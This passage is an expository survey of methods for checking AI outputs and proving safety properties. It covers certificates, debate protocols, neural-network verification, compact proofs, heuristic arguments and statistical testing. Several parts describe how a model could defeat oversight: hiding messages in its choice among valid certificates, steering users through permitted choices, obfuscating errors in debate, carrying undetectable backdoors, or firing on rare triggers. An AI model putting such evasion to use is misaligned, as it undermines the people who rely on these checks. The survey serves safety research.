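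They trained a small language model, with 6.3 million weights, to find greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the model imitates examples that contain a question, the right answer and a valid certificate. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own certificates, and training reinforces only those that the verifier accepts. Annotated transcript learning adds intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm for finding these divisors to the examples. They then tested the models on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

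| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Training with verifier feedback took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for the annotated method. It also requires a model that already produces some valid certificates, because otherwise the model receives no reward. Models trained with the annotated method proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps than the examples contained, so they were not just copying the steps they had seen.

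The percentages in the table are weakly independent evidence, and they could fall sharply on numbers unlike those in the test. The checker's soundness does not depend on them. An accepted answer is equally trustworthy whether it came from the 60% model or the 96% model, though the weaker model leaves its user without a proof more often.

Amit and colleagues report that verifier feedback has since spread widely as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which developers now use on full-scale language models in fields from medical reasoning to robotics. The guarantee has not spread as far as the training method. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that prover-verifier games have mainly been used to train models, whereas a self-proving model faces a fixed verifier each time it answers. If a firm trains a model with a checker and then runs it without one, the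 firm must again rely on a premise about how training generalises to trust a new answer.

Amit and colleagues also needed a separate model for each task and a verifier designed by hand. Other researchers train the verifier too. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) aims for protocols that improve reliability even if they are not mathematically sound. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) seeks a stronger guarantee, a learned verifier that accepts no false chain of reasoning for most problems from a given distribution. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses the question-and-answer format with existing language models and only tests empirically whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. In each case, the trusted base includes a learned model. The guarantee may hold even with the worst possible prover,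 but not if the verifier is replaced.

### Programs and theorems that arrive with proofs

Like monitors, George Necula's proof-carrying code, from 1997, deals with programs written by strangers. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may use only its own part of memory. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's computer derives a logical formula from the program's instructions that, if true, guarantees the program obeys the policy, and a small checker confirms that the proof establishes that formula. If someone alters the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits or the altered program still obeys the policy. The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof, and the owner can run the program without a monitor checking every step.

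In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) proposes that AI systems attach such a proof to every decision. A self-driving car, for example, would prove that its chosen path leaves enough distance to stop. The proof would start from the car's record of its surroundings, so it could not reveal an obstacle that the sensors had missed. Hasan supports the proposal with a theorem that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant decision. However, the theorem concerns statements that combine "this decision complies" with "this case is extremely complex", and it leaves open whether compliance alone could be proved. If it could not, attaching proofs would not help, because there would be no proof to attach.

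AI systems now produce many certificates in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published about 720 manuscripts that an unreleased model wrote after being given roughly 4,000 problems. Many came with files for Lean, a proof assistant, as Kang and Kim describe. A reader can use Lean to check that a formal statement has a proof without trusting the model, though a bug in Lean's kernel could make the check unreliable. Lean's developers fixed several kernel bugs in 2026. OpenAI warned that some results without formal proofs could have issues.

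As with a software specification, the reader must still check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. The catalogue includes Lean statements of a famous open problem (a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis) and lists their review status as unchecked. A model that writes its own definitions could prove something trivial under an impressive name. The premise "this theorem means what its title suggests" therefore passes the substitution test only if the definitions come from people or from a library they trust. Much of the appeal of formal proof is that reading a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading a long proof.

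### Debate, for questions without a short certificate

Nobody knows how to write a program that checks whether the monthly report misleads the manager. The manager can settle small questions, such as whether a payment appears in the ledger, but has no time to examine everything. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, breaks the large question into small ones. One model defends the report and another criticizes it. For example, the critic might claim that the report hides a large payment, and the defender might reply that the payment is part of the "equipment" total. The manager then opens one ledger entry to see who is right.

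The 2018 analysis assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. When computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can hide an error where nobody can find it. Suppose $x$ is the product of two enormous primes, and the dishonest debater claims that $x$ is prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. A quick test can convince both debaters that a factor exists, but finding the false claim would mean factoring $x$, and no efficient algorithm for doing that on an ordinary computer is known. The honest debater therefore knows that the argument is wrong but cannot point to the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has arisen in experiments as well as in theory.

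*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes the honest debater's job easier. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into $q$ subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, only assigns probabilities to them. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the next round examines that subclaim in the same way. She earns a reward proportional to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly. In the last round, the human judge's answer replaces Bob's estimates.

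In the primes example, Bob gives each subclaim a $1/q$ chance of being false. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she probably picks a range without one, where Bob's estimate is off by only $1/q$. If she uses the same strategy again, his error shrinks to about $1/q^2$, and she earns almost nothing.

The protocol works for arguments that do not depend too delicately on their parts. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so has $\rho = 4$. A proof in which all 100 steps must hold has $\rho = 100$. For a debate of depth $d$, the main theorem has two parts:

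- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can secure an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ by answering honestly, whatever Bob does. This may fail on a small share of questions.
- **Soundness.** For every Alice, there is a Bob, with a bounded multiple of her computing effort, who holds her average reward to at most $\Pr[\text{Alice is correct}]/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$. Making $\eta$ smaller requires more effort from Bob.

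A second theorem applies when training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob responds almost as well as possible to Alice, and Alice does almost as well as possible given his responses. She then answers more than $1 - 5\varepsilon$ of questions correctly, provided that her ability to answer the subclaims and the stability of the argument each fail on at most $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions. These conditions are demanding. With $\rho = 4$, $d = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers only if each condition fails on at most about two questions in a million.

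The bound on Bob's effort also contains the factor $q\,2^{3q}$, which exceeds ten billion when each claim has ten subclaims. The proof shows only that a good Bob exists. It constructs him using the correct answers at every step, and nobody has those answers, so training would have to find him some other way. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the co-authors found and repaired the error.

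Several of the premises behind these results fail the substitution test:

| Premise | If the worst models take part |
|---|---|
| The question breaks down into ones the judge can settle | The reason survives, because this is a fact about the question |
| The judge settles those questions correctly | The reason survives only if it covers every question a debater could raise; a good record on ordinary questions is not enough |
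| Alice can answer every subclaim | The reason fails |
| Alice's argument is stable | The reason fails, because Alice chooses the argument |
| Bob is close to the best available opponent | The reason fails, because the worst Bob loses on purpose |

The soundness part doesn't require a capable Alice or a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that the protocol therefore errs towards rejecting true claims when an argument is unstable. But soundness does require a good Bob, and Bob is a learned model. The guarantee is also an average over many questions. When Alice wins a debate about this month's report, the manager has some evidence in the report's favour, but far less certainty than the equation for 53 provides. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic errors by human judges to future work, and they describe debate as one component of a safety case that still has many gaps.

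### What checking leaves open

Most claims that matter for safety have no known certificate. For example, no kind of certificate works in every case for the claim that a program has no exploit. Kang and Kim argue that no checker can settle claims about the world, such as whether a supplier delivered the goods, from axioms and definitions alone, because their truth depends on the state of the world.

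A correct answer can also be harmful. Accurate instructions for making a poison are more dangerous than inaccurate ones. Sometimes the certificate itself is dangerous, because the natural proof that a system is insecure is a working attack. Kang and Kim point out that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and the model that wrote OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts used the same procedure of proposing candidates and keeping those that passed a check.

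Finally, a question may have many correct answers, and a checker that accepts all of them leaves the choice to the model. Even the divisor example allows this. For every whole number $k$,

$$53 = (1 + 3k)\cdot 212 - (1 + 4k)\cdot 159,$$

so a model could hide a message in its choice of $k$, and the checker would accept the certificate every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list a similar risk in debate, where a debater could hide information in its subclaims.

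The same freedom lets a model steer the people who use its answers. Suppose a firm has 20 invoices due and enough cash to pay any 12 of them. There are 125,970 ways to choose, and a checker that tests only the total will accept all of them, so the model can always include a favoured supplier. In the divisor example, the checker can remove the choice by requiring the smallest positive multiplier of 212. The firm could similarly write a rule for who gets paid first, if it knows what rule it wants. It could also have a program choose at random among several valid lists, but if the model draws up those lists, it can put the favoured supplier on all of them.

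## Proofs about the network's weights

A checker examines one answer at a time. A firm that suspects its model of favouring certain suppliers may want a broader guarantee, such as that changing the supplier's name on an invoice never changes whether the model approves it. No single decision can establish this, because the claim also covers what the model would have decided under another name. Schneider's monitors cannot enforce it either, because they judge each run separately. But the weights determine what the network computes for every possible input, so anyone who has them can try to prove the claim by calculation.

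Neural network verification is the study of such proofs. Given a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, a program called a verifier proves that the output for every input in the set meets the condition, finds an input whose output violates it, or stops without an answer. The verifier treats the weights as numbers, so nobody has to know what they mean, and the result is weakly independent of the model.

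### Bounds and cases

A typical network alternates weighted sums with a simple non-linear step. In the networks that researchers verify most often, this step is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Each place where the network applies the function is a unit. Here is a network with two units:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

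Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.

The method that needs the least computation propagates intervals through the network. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and therefore $y \le 2$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. For $y$ to reach 2, both $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ would have to equal 1, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic cannot rule this out because it computes each unit's range separately and ignores that the units share their inputs. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods can "make stupid mistakes" through severe over-approximation, but that they work well in practice.

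Splitting into cases gives the exact answer, because within each case the network is a linear formula, which is easy to bound. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second unit outputs 0 and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_1 < x_2$, the first unit outputs 0 and $y = x_2 - x_1$, which is also at most 1.

These proofs are difficult because each unit is either on or off, and a network with $n$ units can therefore require $2^n$ cases. A network with 300 units, which is tiny by current standards, can require up to $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

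Modern verifiers avoid most of these cases by using sloping lines as bounds. For $z$ between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, so $\text{ReLU}(z) \le (z + 1)/2$. Applying this to both units gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1.$$

The shared inputs cancel, and the proof needs no cases. The lines are still approximate. When $x_1 = x_2$, the true output is 0, but the bound allows anything up to 1. In a deep network, such gaps build up from layer to layer. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound, a procedure that finds bounds that are quick to compute, splits a case in two where the bounds are too loose, and repeats.

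Narrow input ranges also help. If $x_1$ lies between 0.6 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 0.4, the first unit is always on and the second always off, so the proof doesn't need to split into cases. This is one reason researchers often verify small regions around a single input, such as all images that differ slightly from one photograph.

### Why some networks defeat verifiers

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether some input breaks the property being verified, and the certificate is that input. NP-complete problems are at least as hard as every other problem in NP. No known algorithm solves them in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

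The hardness comes from the fact that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

$$\text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$$

outputs 1 if the choice breaks this clause and 0 otherwise. One such unit for each clause, added together, counts the broken clauses. Inputs between 0 and 1 could cheat, since setting every variable to one half also makes this unit output 0. A second output prevents this by adding up $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ over all the variables $x$, which is zero only if each of them is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that can tell whether both outputs can be zero together has solved the puzzle.

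This result concerns the worst networks, and many others can feasibly be verified. If the verifier runs out of time or memory, the firm does not get a false proof, but it gets no proof at all, so it cannot count on having one. Someone who chose the weights maliciously could create a worse problem by planting a backdoor, and cryptographers have built backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect.

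### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The field holds a yearly competition, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Its results on five groups of problems give an idea of the range:

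| Networks | Weights in each | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Turn advice meets set conditions over ranges of flight states | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | Label survives changes to chosen pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small changes to an image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
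| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Label is the same throughout a box of numerical sentence codes | 418 | 662 | 0 |

Verification tools have improved. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes each. The tools are also being tested on a wider range of problems. According to the 2021 textbook, most work concerned the robustness of image classifiers, but the competition now includes power grids, aircraft taxiing, database software and malware detection. Four tools also solved all 100 logic puzzles encoded as networks, with up to 100 variables.

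The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million weights but left 77 of 200 unsettled for transformers almost two thousand times smaller. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, contain more kinds of non-linear step than the older image networks. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the organisers of the transformer problems had removed the ones that a basic method could easily verify. But they had also simplified the transformers, cutting them to two or three layers and replacing one standard component with another easier to analyse. The resulting networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

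Verification tools differ in how far their verdicts can be trusted. When a tool refutes a property, it gives a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network on it. When it reports a property as proved, it usually provides nothing to check, so anyone relying on the result must trust the tool's code and its arithmetic. The arithmetic matters because computers round numbers, while the theorems usually assume exact calculation. On the transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported all 200 properties as proved. Ladner and colleagues caution that these problems may not reveal unsound tools, because the organisers had removed nearly all the ones with known counterexamples. ACT's perfect score is therefore weak evidence, especially since it received ten penalties elsewhere in the competition.

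The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems without a penalty. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. If every "proved" verdict came with a certificate that a small checker could verify, users would have much less need to trust a verifier written by a learned model. Requiring such certificates is one of the organisers' longer-term goals.

### Compact proofs

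General-purpose verifiers use no knowledge of how a network does its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked how much that knowledge would help. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can run a network on all of them and count the correct answers. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. Such a count is a very long proof, taking about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations, and it soon becomes infeasible for longer lists.

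The researchers then worked out how the networks worked. A network gives each of the four numbers a share of its "attention", and a number receives about 3.4 times as much as the number just below it would. The network then copies the number with the most attention. If the inputs include 50 and 20, 50 gets so much more attention that changing the 20 to 21 barely affects the output, so a proof can treat many such inputs together.

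Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies that use this knowledge to different degrees. One shows that a network must answer correctly on a list of four numbers if it does so on certain simpler lists, which contain at most three different numbers. Others go further and replace parts of the network with approximations.

| Proof strategy | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
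|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use approximations based on the interpretation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second and loses another 25 points.

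The last two rows differ in whether they use a technique that corrects the earlier error from interval arithmetic. Suppose we want the smallest value of $f(x, y) + g(y, z)$ but can vary only two variables at a time. Minimising $f$ and $g$ separately may give $y$ different values in each. If $f = y$ and $g = -y$, with $y$ between 0 and 1, the separate minimums add up to −1, although the true sum is always 0. The technique averages $g$ over $z$ and moves that average into $f$ before minimising. In this example, both functions become 0, so the bound is exact.

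Each proof has two parts. The first is an ordinary mathematical argument that a certain calculation $C$ never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design:

$$C(M') \le \text{accuracy}(M') \quad \text{for every network } M'.$$

The second part is a record of running $C$ on the weights of the actual network $M$. If the result is 0.953, then $M$ is at least 95.3% accurate. The first part passes the substitution test because it holds for every network of the design, and the second is a mechanical calculation from this network's weights. The interpretation helped the researchers choose a good $C$, but it appears in neither part, so someone who had never heard of attention could check the result.

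Suppose the researchers had misread the network and believed that it favoured smaller numbers. They would have designed their calculation for the wrong behaviour, and it would probably have returned a bound near zero. The bound would still have been true, because the proof assumes that whatever an interpretation leaves unexplained behaves as badly as possible. A bad interpretation therefore makes the guarantee weaker but not false. Similarly, somebody has to find the multipliers in the divisor certificate, but checking the certificate does not require knowing how they were found.

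This also makes the proofs useful for judging interpretations. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for networks that fitted the interpretation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of any network, and cites Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as further studies that use the method.

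As safety guarantees, the proofs have two weaknesses. First, they bound only the average accuracy. An accuracy of 95.3% leaves room for errors on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and an attacker who can choose the input needs only one of them. Second, calculating the average requires assuming that all inputs are equally likely, which is a premise about how people will use the network.

The second is that small unexplained errors add up. When the researchers approximated each of several weight matrices separately, the worst-case error of the combination was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. For example, ten thousand errors of 0.001 could total 10 if they all had the same sign, but if their signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 0.1. A proof has to allow for 10 until somebody shows why the errors don't all have the same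 sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists, and suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, has tried to put such estimates on a formal footing. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If we know how likely $A$ and $B$ are but know nothing about how they are related, we provisionally take

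$$P(A \text{ and } B) \approx P(A)\,P(B),$$

and revise the estimate if somebody points out a connection. They call reasoning of this kind a heuristic argument.

In the two-unit network from earlier, suppose we choose both inputs at random. Each unit is on half the time, so the rule gives a 1/4 chance that both are on. Once we notice that $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ have opposite signs, the estimate drops to 0. The rule can also work well or fail badly for prime numbers. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, which suggests that there are about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs of primes that differ by 2. Accounting for known connections between the two numbers' chances of being prime raises this estimate by about 30%. The corrected estimate agrees with the available data, though nobody has proved even that there are infinitely many such pairs. The same rule predicts about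 as many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

These estimates are attractive for AI safety because they can cover events too rare for any test to sample. Suppose a model would send out a firm's bank keys only if twenty internal conditions held at once, and each holds in 1% of cases. Multiplying gives a probability of $10^{-40}$. Random testing would miss an event with this probability or one of $10^{-20}$, so it could not distinguish the two. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about logical circuits, where an estimate from the structure can be exponentially faster than sampling. They also hope that such estimates would capture why a quantity has its value, which a tally of test results cannot do.

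But suppose that one phrase in an invoice switches on all twenty conditions at once. The true probability is then the chance that somebody writes the phrase, and the figure of $10^{-40}$ is useless. Nothing in the estimate reveals this problem. As Christiano and colleagues stress, a heuristic probability covers only the uncertainty due to chance and leaves out the possibility that everyone has missed a connection. For example, the first estimate for primes that differ by 1 gave probability 1 to the false claim that there are infinitely many such pairs. The premise "nobody has overlooked an important connection" fails the substitution test, because the worst model is the one whose parts work together in a way that nobody noticed.

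Heuristic arguments also lack the protection against untrustworthy provers that certificates provide. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each either 1 or −1, and we estimate their sum at 0. A valid proof that $A = 1$ raises the estimate to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who wants to mislead will usually be able to find arguments that have this effect. The user of a heuristic argument therefore has to ask which arguments its author left out, whereas the user of a proof can ignore who wrote it.

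A further obstacle is that, when the 2022 paper appeared, nobody had a satisfactory general heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. Simple candidates fail. One takes the midpoint between the proven bounds, but if nothing is known about two yes-or-no questions, it gives each of the four combinations of answers probability 1/2, for a total of 2 instead of 1. The paper's own best attempt often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1.

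### Frontier models and the missing statement

As far as the published record shows, nobody has proved a significant safety property of a frontier language model from its weights. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues found few formal guarantees of safety properties for frontier systems. Among the networks whose sizes Ladner and colleagues list, the largest is an image classifier with 138 million weights, whereas large language models have billions. Researchers have begun to target larger models, and the subtitle of *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) describes it as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

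Faster verifiers would not be enough, because a verifier also needs a precise property to prove. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether a system meets its specification from whether it does what people need. Verification answers only the first question. For ACAS Xu the gap is fairly small, because each of the five inputs is a physical quantity, such as a distance or an angle, and engineers can specify which advice is acceptable over which range. The input to a language model is text, and no range of numbers corresponds to "an honest question about last month's payments".

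The safeNLP problems are an attempt to bridge this gap. One of the two classifiers has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers took sentences that ask this and made variants with the same meaning by changing letters or words or by having a language model rephrase them. A separate learned model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers. For each original sentence, the researchers drew the smallest box containing its variants' lists, and the verifier had to show that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes earlier verifiers for language networks, which also certify that a label stays the same under small numerical changes.

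A proof about such a box is exact, but the box only approximates the meaning it is supposed to capture. A new phrasing of the question may fall outside the box, where the theorem does not apply. The box may also contain points that match no sentence, so some of the 662 refutations may correspond to nothing a user could type. The model that turns sentences into numbers is also part of the trusted base, although the proof does not cover it.

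For the monthly report, the hardest part may be stating the property. If somebody wrote a formula that picked out every misleading report, and a computer could evaluate it, the firm could run it on each report and hold back any it flagged, without proving anything about the weights. A proof would still show in advance that no report would ever need to be held back, but writing the formula would already have solved the problem that made content properties hard. Proofs from weights offer more when a property, such as the rule about suppliers' names, compares the model's answers to different inputs, because no check on a single output can then replace them. Such properties can fail even on well-studied networks. In a smaller track of the 2026 competition, the leading tools refuted all 50 claims that an ACAS Xu network's output moves in only one direction as an input changes.

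A developer could instead try to prove something about the model's internals, for example that it reports what it believes. Wasil and colleagues describe attempts to state such claims formally, which were at an extremely early stage in 2024. Unlike a compact proof, a proof of such a claim would have to assume that an interpretation of the network is correct. A compact proof of accuracy can drop the interpretation that inspired it because accuracy is defined by inputs and outputs alone. To prove that a network reports its beliefs, somebody must first decide which of its calculations count as beliefs. If they decide wrongly, the model may still be lying even if the proof is valid.

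## Statistical guarantees from tests

Verifiers cannot yet handle networks the size of a large language model, but anyone with access to such a model can test it. A tester runs the model on many inputs, judges each output, and uses the results to compute a statistical bound on how often the model fails. This doesn't require the model's weights or a theory of what they mean, but the safety argument does need a premise about how the tests relate to ordinary use.

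### What a clean record supports

In the invoice example, reviewers found nothing misleading in 2,000 trial reports. Suppose each report has the same probability $p$ of being misleading, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ reports in a row are all clean is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a long clean record takes a lot of luck. If we refuse to assume luck rarer than one in twenty, the largest $p$ we still have to take seriously satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

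$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. For 2,000 clean reports, the bound is 0.15%. Its confidence level is 95%, which means that a tester who always uses this method will state too low a bound at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular model meets the bound also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the tests, so it need not be 95%.

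When a model fails some tests, testers often use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains every failure rate under which the observed number of failures would not be too surprising. With 12 failures in 200 trials, it runs from about 3% to 10%.

Ten times as many clean tests lower the bound only tenfold. After 3,000 clean days, which is more than eight years, the firm can claim only that the failure rate is at most one per 1,000 days. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in $10^9$ hours, and showing that through testing would take about $3 \times 10^9$ clean hours, or 340,000 years. Safety cases for AI can require similar numbers of tests. Clymer and colleagues suggest keeping the chance of catastrophe below 0.1%. Over a million uses of a model, that means a failure rate below one in a billion per use, which would take three billion clean tests to show.

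### Software that must almost never fail

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a computer with a target failure probability of $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the computer would fail about once in $10^{10}$ hours, so testers running a single copy could expect to wait over a million years for one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years. Some engineers hoped to do better by extrapolating from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experimental program. Programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

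Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it on evidence. Suppose an observer has no prior information about a program's failure rate and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failing. On their analysis, the observer should give it a probability of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

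of surviving another $t$ hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the odds of another 1,000 are even, and the chance of a billion is one in a million.

A strong prior belief could close the gap, but nearly all the confidence would then come from that belief rather than from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a 1,000-hour test supports a median life of a million hours only for someone who essentially believed that figure already. A developer's good record does not justify such a strong belief. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next attempt an 11/12 probability of success. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, since it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

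In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they returned to the subject and denied having set any fixed numerical limit. What testers can claim depends on how much failure-free testing they can afford, and cheap computers had made it feasible to simulate a great deal. It is then uncertain whether the simulation is faithful and whether the judge of the outputs can be trusted. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also leaves the matter unresolved. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level while recognising that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

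Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. The monthly report fits this exception well, because the firm needs twelve a year and could generate thousands in a day. But somebody has to check those thousands for subtle omissions, and if the reviewer misses the omissions in a report, the test record counts that report as correct.

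### Conformal prediction

A bound on the failure rate helps a firm decide whether to use a model. Conformal prediction instead replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one.

Suppose the model sorts invoices into budget categories and gives each category a probability, and the firm will tolerate a 10% error rate. The firm takes 99 invoices that played no part in training, has an accountant confirm their correct categories, and proceeds as follows:

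1. Give each of the 99 invoices a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct category.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold $q$.
3. For a new invoice, output every category whose score is at most $q$.

If $q = 0.85$, the set contains every category that the model gives at least 15%. An invoice that the model rates 60% equipment, 30% repairs and 10% travel gets the set {equipment, repairs}.

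The correct category lies in the set with probability at least 90%, and a counting argument shows why. Put the new invoice's score for its correct category together with the other 99. If all 100 invoices come from the same source in random order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at most $q$ exactly when it ranks among the lowest 90, which has probability 90/100. (Ties can only help.) With $n$ calibration examples and an error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score, and the correct answer $Y$ for a new input $X$ lies in the output set $C(X)$ with

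$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The premise, which statisticians call exchangeability, is that shuffling the examples would not change the probability of any outcome. No step assumes that the model is good. If the model is useless, its scores are high, so the threshold rises and the sets grow to include nearly every category. The guarantee still holds, but the firm learns very little from such sets.

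The guarantee also holds only on average. If 5% of invoices are fraudulent, the sets could contain the right category for 94% of honest invoices and 14% of fraudulent ones and still reach 90% overall.

Conformal risk control extends the method to other kinds of loss and lets a system withhold an answer when its confidence is low. Its results with language models are modest. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares three statistical bounds at strict targets, and the most successful certified 80 of 716 configurations. The certificates were reliable, with one violation among 409 across five runs. But on a set of open-ended questions where the average risk was 80%, no configuration was certified, even at a 20% risk target. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) applies the idea to systems that use language models in several stages.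 On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the system failed certification at risk limits of 20% and 25% and passed from 30% upwards. These methods make a weak model's errors manageable, but they do not establish failure rates as low as one in a billion.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies the answer to a single input instead of an average over many. Take any classifier $f$ that labels images. Define a new classifier $g$ whose answer for an image $x$ is the label that $f$ returns most often when a program adds random noise, normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every pixel. If $f$ returns the label $A$ on a share $p_A > 1/2$ of the noisy copies, then $g$ returns $A$ for every image within distance

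$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

of $x$. Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. For $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is $1.28\,\sigma$.

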